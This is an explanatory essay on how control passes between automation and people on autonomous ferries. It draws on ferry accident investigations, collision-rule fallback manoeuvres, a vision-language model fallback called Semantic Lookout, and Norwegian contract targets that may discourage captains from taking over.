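On the evening of 18 October 2024, the passenger ferry *Radisson* struck a wharf at 6.3 knots while crossing the St Lawrence from Lévis to Québec. The ferry had no automated crossing system. A person was in command throughout and was trying to transfer engine control from one bridge station to another. The Maritime Executive's *Failed Control Transfer Caused Ferry to Hit Dock, Injuring Two* summarises the 2026 investigation report by Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB).

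In 2022 the Société des traversiers du Québec replaced the engine and the bridge controls on its 1954 ferry *Radisson*. Chains had connected the old levers at the three stations, so they all moved together. The new electronic levers were not linked, so before a station could take command, an officer had to set its lever to roughly match the one at the station giving up control.

The ferry finished loading at about 1718, with 94 passengers and nine crew. It would berth port side to, so the master began to transfer control from the starboard station to the port station and walked across the bridge. Shortly after 1722, with the ferry making about 10 knots, he moved the port lever to slow the ferry, but the engine did not respond, and the corner between wharves 91 and 92 was about 250 metres ahead.

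The bridge team tried to take control from the other two stations and failed. Another vessel lay at wharf 91, directly in the ferry's path, so the master steered to port to avoid her. The *Radisson* hit the corner seconds before 1724. Nobody had sounded the general alarm or warned the passengers over the loudspeakers.

Four passengers and one crew member were injured. The impact threw one passenger down a ladderway, injuring her seriously, and threw the chief engineer into an electrical panel. The headline's figure of two probably refers to this pair, since the article itself gives five. Le Carrefour de Québec's *Le chiffre du jour* (2026) also gives five. Several cars slid into each other and were damaged.

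TSB's *Marine transportation safety investigation M24C0256* records that the crew first reported a total failure of the engine's bridge control system. It would have looked like one from the port station, because a console that has not received control behaves the same way when somebody moves the lever as one that has broken down, although the remedies differ.

According to The Maritime Executive, the investigators found that the master would have had few signs on the bridge that the transfer had failed. No sound told him whether a transfer had worked, and sunlight made the small indicator lights difficult to read. The owner's written procedure lacked the detail crews needed to complete or check a transfer. The owner had rated hitting a wharf as a high risk after the refit and planned to train the crews, but investigators found no record of training on the new system.

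Transfers had also failed aboard the *Radisson* that spring, and one failure ended in a collision with a dock. Crews had asked for clearer instructions and a third person on the bridge, but had received neither by October. A week after the accident, the Société des traversiers du Québec (2024) announced that it had improved the transfer system and added sound signals, and it put the ferry back into service.

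On an automated ferry, the same fault could leave the navigator moving a dead lever while the software, or nothing at all, controls the ship. The master learned of the failure only when he needed the engine. Suppose a ferry stops from 10 knots in about 320 metres, roughly what *Verity*'s sister ship would have needed. If her crew also need a minute to try the other consoles, they should test the lever at least 630 metres from the berth. Slowing down slightly early is a good enough test, so it adds no work to a normal crossing.

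### Levers that do not match

Another ferry accident that year also involved the requirement for matching levers, this time with an automatic system steering. On 21 June 2024 the New Zealand ferry *Aratere* left Picton and the crew engaged the autopilot, expecting a programmed turn of three degrees to the right. The ferry had already passed the point for that turn, so the autopilot went on to the next turn, which was 34 degrees towards the shore. Marine Link's *Lack of Familiarity with New Control System Led to Grounding* (2026) reports that the bridge team reacted quickly but could not regain the steering, so they put the engines astern. The ferry grounded while slowing down, and nobody was hurt.

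The steering system was new here too. The bridge team could move control between consoles only if the rudder settings on both agreed within two degrees or they used a force-takeover function. Nobody had trained them on either feature. The operator had treated the new equipment as a like-for-like replacement.

The condition has a good purpose, as the trawler *Kirkella* showed when her crew passed propulsion control from the bridge to the engine room with the two levers set differently. She ran into the tug *Shovette*, moored ahead of her, and the tug partially sank. MAIB (2024) found that the rules, as the ship's classification society interpreted them, allowed a transfer with mismatched levers. Among the lessons that IMCA's *MAIB: vessel collision caused by mismatch between bridge and engine room control* passes on is that the people at both stations should check that the settings agree.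 (IMCA is a trade association of marine contractors.)

If a system transfers control only when the new console's settings match the current commands, it can keep control from someone who urgently needs it. Without that requirement, the ship can lurch when control changes hands. On an automated ferry the settings will almost certainly differ. For example, the software may be holding 60% thrust and 15 degrees of rudder while the navigator's joystick is at zero. If the navigator's console takes effect at once, the ferry straightens up and loses thrust in the middle of an avoiding turn.

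Two designs avoid this. Small motors can move the navigator's levers to match the software's commands, much as the chains did on the old *Radisson*. Or the ferry can keep the software's last settings after the takeover until the navigator moves a lever. The motors are better because he can see and feel what the system is doing before he takes over, but they add a part that can break. Either design would fit the MASS Code's call for an override that gives control immediately, unlike a two-degree condition with no override.

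Sound signals do not always prevent a loss of control. IMCA's *MAIB: Who is in control?* (2023) describes a ferry on which an officer took control by pressing a button and confirmed it with a second press, and a tone sounded if the joysticks did not match. The crew still lost control and nearly grounded the ferry before they regained it.

Taking control can also be too easy. Shortly before the supply vessel *Jack Edwards* collided with a cargo ship off Guyana in March 2024, her second mate went to another panel to switch on the thrusters and accidentally took control from the chief mate for 57 seconds, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB* (2026), which covers the American investigators' report. The steering was already in poor condition, so the accidental transfer was only part of the cause. With a remote operation centre, the person who loses control this way may be on the ferry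 while the person who took it is ashore. Every console should therefore show a change of control, and the person who loses control should have to acknowledge it unless someone uses the emergency override.

The procedure also has to say what to do after one failed attempt. Marine Link reports a case in which the chief officer kept pressing the same button to get the steering back. The master used the emergency override after about a minute and it worked, but by then it was too late to turn. A navigator who presses once and gets no response should go straight to the override. Crews can practise this at the berth in a few minutes, and should do so after every software update that affects the controls.

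### When nobody answers

If the navigator has not taken control by the deadline, the ferry needs a fallback manoeuvre. The usual options are slowing down, stopping and holding position, and turning away from danger. Under the MASS Code, the owner should have tested the manoeuvre beforehand, which is hard to do for hazards that nobody anticipated.

Such hazards include a burning boat and a floating flag marking divers below. Ordinary avoidance software may detect both as obstacles and plan a course that clears them by the normal margin, which is too close when a diver may surface away from the flag. Christensen and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text and answers in text.

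Semantic Lookout controls the vessel between an alert and an operator ashore taking over. A fast monitor that uses little computing power checks the camera images for anything unlike the vessel's past experience and raises the alert. A second program marks which parts of the image are water, draws short possible tracks there, discards any that come too close to something solid, and numbers the rest. A vision-language model is given the numbered image and selects one track, or holds position if it is unsure, with a brief reason. The vessel follows that track until the alert clears or the operator moves a joystick, which overrides it immediately. The model cannot draw its own track or change the voyage plan.

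The researchers tested it in several ways:

- On 40 harbour scenes, they measured how well various models understood what was happening and how long they took. Models that answered in under 10 seconds kept most of the understanding of the slower, more capable ones.
- They compared the chosen tracks with those that people judged acceptable or best, taking the majority of three answers from the model. It did better than simple rules that looked only at geometry, such as keeping course or staying put.
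- In scenes with a fire, its choices increased the distance from the fire.
- In one run on the water, the whole chain worked, from the alert through the fallback manoeuvre to the operator's takeover.

These results show that a language model can recognise a dangerous scene and choose sensibly from a short list of options. The short list is the most convincing part of the design, because even a wrong choice keeps the vessel in open water, away from anything the camera has marked as solid. Ten seconds is also short compared with the time a person needs, although a ferry at 10 knots travels about 50 metres in that time.

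Much less follows for a ferry in traffic. The system uses only cameras, and it draws the tracks from a single image, which shows where the water is now but not where a crossing ship will be in four minutes. The rules it beat were simplified versions of the avoidance software that a ferry would carry. Its agreement with people about a burning boat is not evidence that its choices satisfy Rule 15 or Rule 17. On the Sognefjord, such a model might usefully supply the avoidance software with information such as "divers, keep well away", but choosing the manoeuvre would still require radar tracks and the ferry's role towards each vessel.

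There is also a legal question about how "predefined" such a fallback is. Christensen and colleagues, working from a draft of the MASS Code, argue that the model only selects from approved manoeuvres. An authority could accept that and still ask how the owner tested the selection, since 40 scenes are a small sample of what can happen in a harbour.

### Does stopping comply with the rules?

Stopping is the obvious fallback for a ferry waiting for her navigator to take control. Rule 8(e) supports it, because it requires a vessel to slow down or stop if she needs more time to assess the situation. But if the ferry is the stand-on vessel, stopping conflicts with Rule 17, which requires her to keep her course and speed.

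The conflict does not arise if the ferry stops early enough. The duty to keep course and speed applies only when there is a risk of collision, so a ferry that stops with no other vessel on a steady bearing breaks no rule. If a ship then approaches from the ferry's port side, the ferry keeps her course and speed by staying where she is. It is therefore best for an unanswered call to lead to a stop well before the next encounter, which favours a short deadline for answering when traffic is light.

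Once an encounter has begun, the right fallback depends on the ferry's role:

| Situation when the deadline passes | Fallback that best fits the rules | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No risk of collision | Stop and hold position | Another vessel arrives later |
| Ferry must give way | Stop, or turn boldly to starboard | The ferry stops in a third vessel's path |
| Ferry must hold on | Keep course and speed, sound five short blasts | The software may be steering outside its limits |
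| Other ship is plainly not giving way | Stop, or turn far to starboard | The other ship turns late to pass astern |
| Fog, other ship seen only by radar | Reduce to the lowest steering speed, or stop | A vessel comes up from behind |
| Final approach to the berth | Stop short of the quay | Wind pushes the ferry ashore |

The third row is the difficult case. If the system has requested a handover because its sensors are failing, it may not identify the ferry as the stand-on vessel, or even detect the other vessel. Continuing at 9 knots without reliable sensors is hard to defend under Rules 5 and 6. Stopping may confuse a ship that was about to pass behind the ferry, but it gives everyone more time and reduces the damage if the two collide. A court would probably prefer stopping, but would also question the owner about why nobody was at the controls.

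The ferry can make the stop less confusing by signalling it. Under Rule 34(a), a power-driven vessel that is reversing her engines in sight of another must sound three short blasts. This tells the other officer what the ferry is doing several minutes before he could tell from his radar. In restricted visibility, a vessel that has stopped but is still under way sounds two prolonged blasts every two minutes instead of one. A system that can stop the ferry automatically must also be able to change the signal automatically.

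Rule 3(i) counts a vessel as under way unless she is at anchor, made fast to the shore or aground. A ferry lying still in the middle of the Sognefjord is none of these, so the steering rules still apply to her. If she is heading north and an outbound ship approaches from her starboard side, the ferry may have to keep clear. *Alexandra 1* had that duty at only about 2 knots. It is less certain whether a vessel that is not moving at all also has it, but the owner of an unattended ferry would take a legal risk by assuming she does not.

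Mid-fjord is therefore a poor place for a ferry to hold position. If its avoidance software still works, it might do better to carry on to a waiting area near the far shore, out of the through traffic. That takes less than ten minutes from the middle of the Lavik–Oppedal route. Carrying on is clearly better than holding position if only the docking system has failed, but clearly worse if the radar has failed, so a ferry needs several fallback manoeuvres and a tested way of choosing among them.

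#### "Not under command"

A ferry that cannot avoid other vessels could in principle signal that it is not under command, by showing two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day. Under Rule 18, almost all other vessels, including sailing and fishing vessels, must keep out of the way of a vessel not under command. The COLREGs do not settle whether a ferry waiting for someone to take control may use the signal.

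Rule 3(f) defines a vessel not under command as one that "through some exceptional circumstance is unable to manoeuvre as required by these Rules" and so cannot keep out of the way of another vessel. The definition does not depend on whether anyone is in command, and it does not limit the cause to a broken engine or rudder. A ferry whose software has shut down with nobody at the controls is as unable to give way as one with a jammed rudder, and other skippers would be safer if they knew this.

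It is doubtful that a ferry counts as "not under command" when her navigator fails to answer a call to take control. An unanswered call may not be an "exceptional circumstance" if the owner's own safety case expects a few each year, and a ferry that can still stop or turn to starboard is not wholly "unable to manoeuvre". If she claimed the status anyway, she would be expecting a fishing boat to keep out of her way because her navigator was in the cabin. Showing the lights for that status without being entitled to them would also breach Rule 20(b), which forbids a vessel to show lights at night that others could mistake for those in the rules.

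The case for the signal is stronger when a ferry has lost the means of steering or stopping altogether, whether or not anyone is on board. The *Radisson* came close to this, but her steering still worked and she had only about a minute before the impact, too little for lights to help anyone. For a ferry that has merely stopped and is waiting, Rule 36 is a less contentious option, since it lets any vessel attract attention with light or sound signals that others cannot mistake for a signal authorised elsewhere in the rules. A recorded radio call with the ferry's name, her position and the fact that she has stopped would give nearby ships more information than two red lights, although it would not oblige them to give way and a kayaker would not hear it.

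Before the ferry enters service, the owner should ask the national authority whether it accepts the signal, and for which failures. The software must switch the lights off as soon as the navigator has confirmed that the controls respond, because from that moment the ferry has to keep clear like any other.

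## Pressures against taking over

A navigator who has enough time and working controls may still leave the system engaged when he should take over. He may expect it to handle the situation, or he may have stopped watching. After a few years of automatic crossings, he may doubt that he can still berth the ferry by hand. On the Lavik–Oppedal route, he will also know that taking over can cost his employer money.

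### The intervention targets

Two researchers at NTNU, Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos, have criticised the route's contract in an opinion piece for Teknisk Ukeblad, a Norwegian engineering magazine. Aalberg studies how far bridge officers trust automation. Alsos is a professor of interaction design who worked on the Trondheim control-room trials. They report that the roads administration requires Fjord1 to log every human intervention in the automatic functions, and that it sets targets for leaving the automation alone:

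| | From 2027 | By 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Departures without an intervention | at least 10% | 80% |
| Consecutive days without an intervention | at least 5 | 20 |

If Fjord1 falls too far short of its targets, it loses 12 million Norwegian kroner (NOK). The deduction grows every year and could total NOK 240 million if the company misses the targets every year from 2027 to 2034. The administration keeps the ticket income and pays the operator a fixed fee, so Fjord1 could not recover a deduction by carrying more cars.

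The target for consecutive days is much stricter than the other. Suppose one ferry makes 30 crossings a day, and its crew have good reason to take over on one crossing in 100, at random. They leave the system alone on 99% of departures, which beats even the 2034 target. But they would wait about two weeks, on average, for five clear days in a row, and more than four years for 20. If they had to take over on only one crossing in 200, they would still wait about four and a half months for 20 clear days in a row. If the administration counts all four ferries together, a run that long would practically never happen.

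A crew that takes over only when it should can still miss a target for consecutive days without a takeover. The pressure also grows as the run gets longer, because a captain on the nineteenth day knows that one takeover resets the count to zero.

If automatic collision avoidance arrives only in 2028, then in 2027, the first year, the navigator must steer by hand whenever the ferry has to keep clear of a ship. One departure in ten may well meet no such ship, but five whole days without one seem very unlikely on a busy fjord. Either the contract defines an intervention more narrowly than Aalberg and Alsos do, perhaps by counting only the functions already in service, or the crews could meet the target only by neglecting Rule 15, which the administration can hardly have intended.

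### Does a takeover for safety count?

Statens vegvesen's competition rules, *Drift av riksvegferjesambandet E39 Lavik ‐ Oppedal* (2024), tie sanctions to the commitments each bidder made in a form showing, ferry by ferry, which functions would be working by 1 January of each year. Clause 5.5 of the contract provides for sanctions if a company breaks these commitments, and a separate annex sets out the sanctions model. The competition rules do not define an intervention or exempt one made for safety. Aalberg and Alsos mention no exemption either. In their account, every takeover is counted, including one by a captain who only wants to stay in practice.

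The annex may treat safety takeovers differently. If it does, Fjord1 should tell its captains so in writing before the first automatic crossing, because a captain who does not know will probably assume that every takeover counts.

An exemption for necessary takeovers would cover obvious dangers, in which any captain would act anyway, but doubtful cases would stay on the tally. Suppose a captain takes over because a yacht looks as if it may turn towards the ferry. If the yacht holds its course, he cannot prove that the takeover was necessary. He could not prove it either if the yacht turned and he avoided it easily.

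### Why the buyer wants a count

Aalberg and Alsos suppose that the administration wants to press shipping companies into offering good enough technology, which they call understandable. The competition rules support this view. The administration hoped that its new requirements would spur automation in ferry services, and it scored bids out of 100, with 60 points for price, 30 for automation and 10 for feasibility. A bid 10% more expensive than the cheapest lost six points, so it could still win with a sufficiently higher automation score. When judging automation, the administration looked for as little human intervention as possible, but also for robust solutions and a capable control centre.

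A buyer that pays for automation needs some way to find out whether it works. Without a count of hands-off crossings, a company could install every required function and let its crews keep steering by hand. A log of these crossings is easy to audit, and a company can't easily fill it with a demonstration on a calm day.

Some takeovers are also mistakes. In the Storfjorden simulator trials, most officers took over during one manoeuvre that the experts considered sound. A needless takeover can breach Rule 8(b) or Rule 17, so a little pressure to leave the system alone might improve some officers' decisions.

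When Statens vegvesen began planning the contract, it invited the industry to an early conference. The invitation, *Tidlig invitasjon Dialogkonferanse digitalisering og automatisering i ferjedriften* (2021), lists more value for money and effective use of new technology among the administration's main goals, along with its policy of no deaths or serious injuries in traffic. Counting interventions directly serves the two economic goals, but it serves safety only if crews still take over when they should.

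The ferries need the Norwegian Maritime Authority's approval, but that approval covers a particular division of work between people and machines, and a payment deduction can change how the people behave. The administration therefore has reason not to treat safety as the authority's job alone. If an applicant's risk assessment assumes that the captain will step in at the first sign of trouble, it should include the payment terms among the hazards.

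### The threshold in doubtful cases

Aalberg and Alsos expect that anyone would take over in clear danger, whatever the consequences. They worry about unclear situations. They think the sanctions will make captains more reluctant to take control when they have only a vague feeling that something is wrong.

Their evidence comes from earlier research on ferry contracts, in which they found that crews felt pressure from the terms and sometimes sailed a little faster to keep to the timetable. Sailing slightly faster is a small, everyday choice, however, and does not show how much a deduction would delay a takeover. Nobody has yet measured that delay, and the Lavik–Oppedal ferries had made no automatic crossings in service when the two researchers wrote. Their prediction is still the more plausible one, because a captain in doubt has by definition no strong reason of his own to take over despite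 the deduction.

Under the collision rules, however, a captain who has any doubt must assume there is a risk of collision (Rule 7) and take avoiding action in ample time (Rule 8(a)). In the earlier example, in which a ferry and a ship close at 8 metres per second, the distance between them shrinks by about a quarter of a mile each minute. A captain who waits two minutes to be sure loses half a mile, and probably the chance to make a moderate turn.

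Under Rule 2(a), neither the captain nor Fjord1 could excuse the delay in taking over by pointing to the contract. Fjord1's position would be worse if it had tied bonuses to the log or questioned captains about individual takeovers. Rule 2 does not list the roads administration among those who answer for neglect, although the administration wrote the targets.

A needless takeover costs the captain's company money. But if he waits and the ferry hits the quay, he is likely to get the blame, because the industry often blames captains even when technology or the organisation contributed to the accident, according to Aalberg and Alsos.

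### Long hours of watching

Financial pressure affects a captain's decision to take over only if the captain has noticed that something may be wrong. MAIB's annual report of July 2025 found no sign that significant collisions between merchant ships were becoming rarer. According to Marine Link, the report added that people are poor monitors and can be reluctant to use functions that would alert them to problems. *Polesie*'s chief officer had no closest point of approach (CPA) alarm switched on when the ship collided with *Verity*.

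In the survey discussed below, a Norwegian officer described the opposite habit, saying that crews become dulled because they expect an alarm for everything. On the same bridge, one officer can stop looking because he expects the equipment to warn him, while a colleague has switched the warning off because it sounded too often.

The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, reviewed 471 casualties from 2005 to 2025 with support from Lloyd's Register Foundation. *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology*, in The Maritime Executive, summarizes the review. In 43.1% of the cases, at least one human-factor cause involved equipment and workplace conditions. Where technology played a part, people had misused, misunderstood or ignored a system more often than the system had failed.

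Technology was the direct cause in only 35 cases. Failures of safety management also contributed to 89% of these and inadequate resourcing to 77%, so inattentive officers do not fully explain the accidents in the review. Because the review covers only voyages that ended in an accident, it does not show how often an officer ignores a warning without an accident following, or how often a warning prevents a collision.

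In the Trondheim experiment, half an hour of passive watching bored people but hardly affected their takeovers. That is mildly reassuring for a single 20-minute crossing, but it is weak evidence of how well a captain would take over in his third year of trouble-free crossings, when he knows from experience that the system works.

False alarms also discourage operators from taking over. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) describes the morning of 23 March 2019 on the cruise ship *Viking Sky*, when the engine control room received 18 alarms for low lubricating oil between five and nine o'clock. Each cleared within a few seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off the Norwegian coast with 1,373 people on board, the protective automation shut down the generators. The ship lost all propulsion and drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding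 before the engineers restarted the generators.

Porathe thinks the engineers presumably did not realise that the warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown, though he was working from an interim report and press coverage before the investigation had finished. He mainly criticises the design, which gave nobody the chance to risk damaging the engines by running them for the half hour the ship needed to reach shelter. An owner who responded to inattentive crews by removing their means of overriding the system would create the same problem, and on this ship the engineers who had missed the meaning of the alarms were also the people who saved it.

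### The survey of 1,009 officers

Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik, a professor at NTNU, analysed what 1,009 masters and mates on Norwegian ships wrote about the safety of automation in answer to open questions. The study's title, given in full in Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026), describes the method as a mixed-method topic model. A topic model is a statistical technique that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, and researchers then work out what each group is about.

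The officers' answers fell into 12 themes, which Teknisk Ukeblad lists with examples. Several concern the equipment's reliability, its backups and its behaviour in bad weather. One officer would not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves of more than four metres unless it followed the bad-weather route, as his own ship does. Other officers asked who would evacuate the passengers or do the maintenance, and whether owners would use automation as an excuse to cut the safety crew.

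Many officers worried most about losing their own skills, becoming dulled by "just sitting there" and depending too much on the system. This surprised Aalberg, who had expected them to worry about the technology. He compares the officers to drivers who have got used to satellite navigation and an automatic gearbox and must suddenly read a map and change gear.

The sample is large, and the researchers say that no study of its kind is larger. But open answers show what officers are thinking about, not how well they would perform. Officers also have jobs to protect, which could bias their answers about crew size. This is less of a concern when an officer admits that his own abilities may decline.

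Ferry captains have more practice to lose to automation than officers on the open sea, because they now dock so often. A captain who berths by hand 15 times in a working day would do it three times if the system handled 80% of the dockings. If he took over only when the system had trouble docking, those three would be the ones in the strongest wind, and he would have less practice to prepare him for them.

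The survey also points to a problem of trust. *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*, an article from the Norwegian industry network Ocean Autonomy Cluster on Aalberg and Alsos's criticism, explains that Aalberg studies whether officers' trust matches the system's real reliability. Officers who trust it too little take over when its manoeuvres are sound, and those who trust it too much take over late or not at all. Raising every officer's trust would help the first group but make the second worse.

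Suppliers mostly try to raise trust in their systems. The German company Anschütz reported that its avoidance system performed excellently in more than 250 collision scenarios in waters such as the Kiel Fjord, according to Marine Link. A captain also needs to hear about the failures. In the Lighthouse simulations, the ship being overtaken never kept her course and speed. An officer who had seen that happen a few times would know when to get ready to take over.

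### Practice takeovers

Aalberg and Alsos recommend frequent practice in taking control, and the officers in the survey asked for good training, including in how to monitor. The Nautical Institute's review also identifies familiarisation with the particular ship and realistic training as important for introducing technology safely. The accidents of the *Radisson* and the *Aratere*, whose crews had no recorded training on the new controls that failed them, also suggest that such training matters. This evidence concerns learning to use equipment and does not establish how quickly a captain's ship-handling fades or how many hand-steered crossings would preserve it. A company would therefore have to choose an interval between such crossings and test its captains to see whether it is short enough.

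Even under an 80% target, crews may steer one crossing in five by hand, which is six a day for the ferry with 30 crossings. Only the target for consecutive days rules out practice. The administration could solve this by leaving planned practice out of the count, or by dropping the consecutive-days target and keeping the percentage.

Captains should begin a planned practice takeover only when there is no risk of collision, so that they don't confuse other vessels. They can then steer the rest of the crossing and berth the ferry, preferably in a moderate wind as well as in a calm. This improves their ship handling but not their judgement of traffic. To train that judgement, a company needs a simulator in which the system sometimes misses a vessel and no alarm sounds, because captains who practise only after a planned signal learn to wait for one.

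Captains should also do some of their practice with the software in control. The officers who asked for long pilot periods with people on board, and for outside experts to assess the companies' proposals, had the right idea. During a pilot period, the captain can watch the system closely on every kind of crossing and learn when it acts differently than he would.

### A log without penalties

Abolishing the log would be a mistake, because the company needs it to learn how long its own navigators take to respond, and a supplier needs it to learn which manoeuvres make captains uneasy.

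Penalties for taking over can lead captains to do so only when they are certain it is necessary. The log will then contain few takeovers, and the system will look better than it is. A neutral log would record the time, the traffic and the captain's reason, and would not affect the company's payment or the captain's standing. Reviewers should also look at crossings on which nobody took over but another vessel passed uncomfortably close, because the log does not show takeovers that should have happened but did not.

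The case for this approach rests on reasoning and on the researchers' observations of timetable pressure, since nobody has compared crews under the two kinds of log. The approach also leaves the buyer without its check on the technology. The administration could instead deduct money for the handovers that the system itself requests, which a captain cannot influence. But the supplier could then improve its figures by making the system request fewer handovers, and a missed request is worse than an unnecessary takeover.

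A better check would build on the form the bidders filled in. An independent assessor could test each promised function every year, in stated conditions and with difficult traffic, and the administration could pay according to the result. This would cost more than counting log entries, but much less than a deduction of NOK 12 million.

### Fewer ferries for each operator

Operators ashore may also take over late because they have several vessels to watch. The European research project MUNIN, in which Porathe took part, envisaged each operator watching six ships on the open ocean, fewer in complicated waters and probably only one during mooring. Porathe proposes assigning operators to different readiness levels over a shift, so that busy and quiet periods alternate and the automation can allow for the time each operator may need to respond.

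MUNIN's estimates were for a control centre that did not exist. The Trondheim trials provide better, though still imperfect, evidence that operators cope worse with more ferries. Neither source establishes how many ferries one operator can safely supervise in a fjord.

A rough calculation suggests that one operator can supervise only a small number of ferries. Suppose each ferry starts an approach to a berth every half hour and each approach needs the operator's undivided attention for five minutes. Even if no two approaches overlap, four ferries take up 20 minutes in every 30, during which the operator cannot watch the other three in mid-fjord. The centre would then depend on the crews aboard to notice anything the system missed.

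Another person on the bridge may prompt the captain to act. Douglas Owen, a human-factors consultant who took part in a Finnish project on ship automation, told Marine Link that a human look-out may step in when circumstances draw the officer's attention elsewhere. He thinks a digital crew member would have to be very sophisticated to do the same. A company that replaces the look-out with cameras may therefore lose that prompt.

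Porathe doubts that remote operators who have lost their ship-handling skills could steer entirely by hand. He suggests that they set a heading and speed, or drag the route on a chart, and let the software control the rudder and thrusters, with a joystick for emergencies. This would often be enough to avoid collisions, because most manoeuvres that satisfy Rules 8 and 17 consist of one large turn or a stop. Operators would still need ship-handling skills at the quay, where they may have to hold a 120-metre ferry against a crosswind after the docking system has failed.
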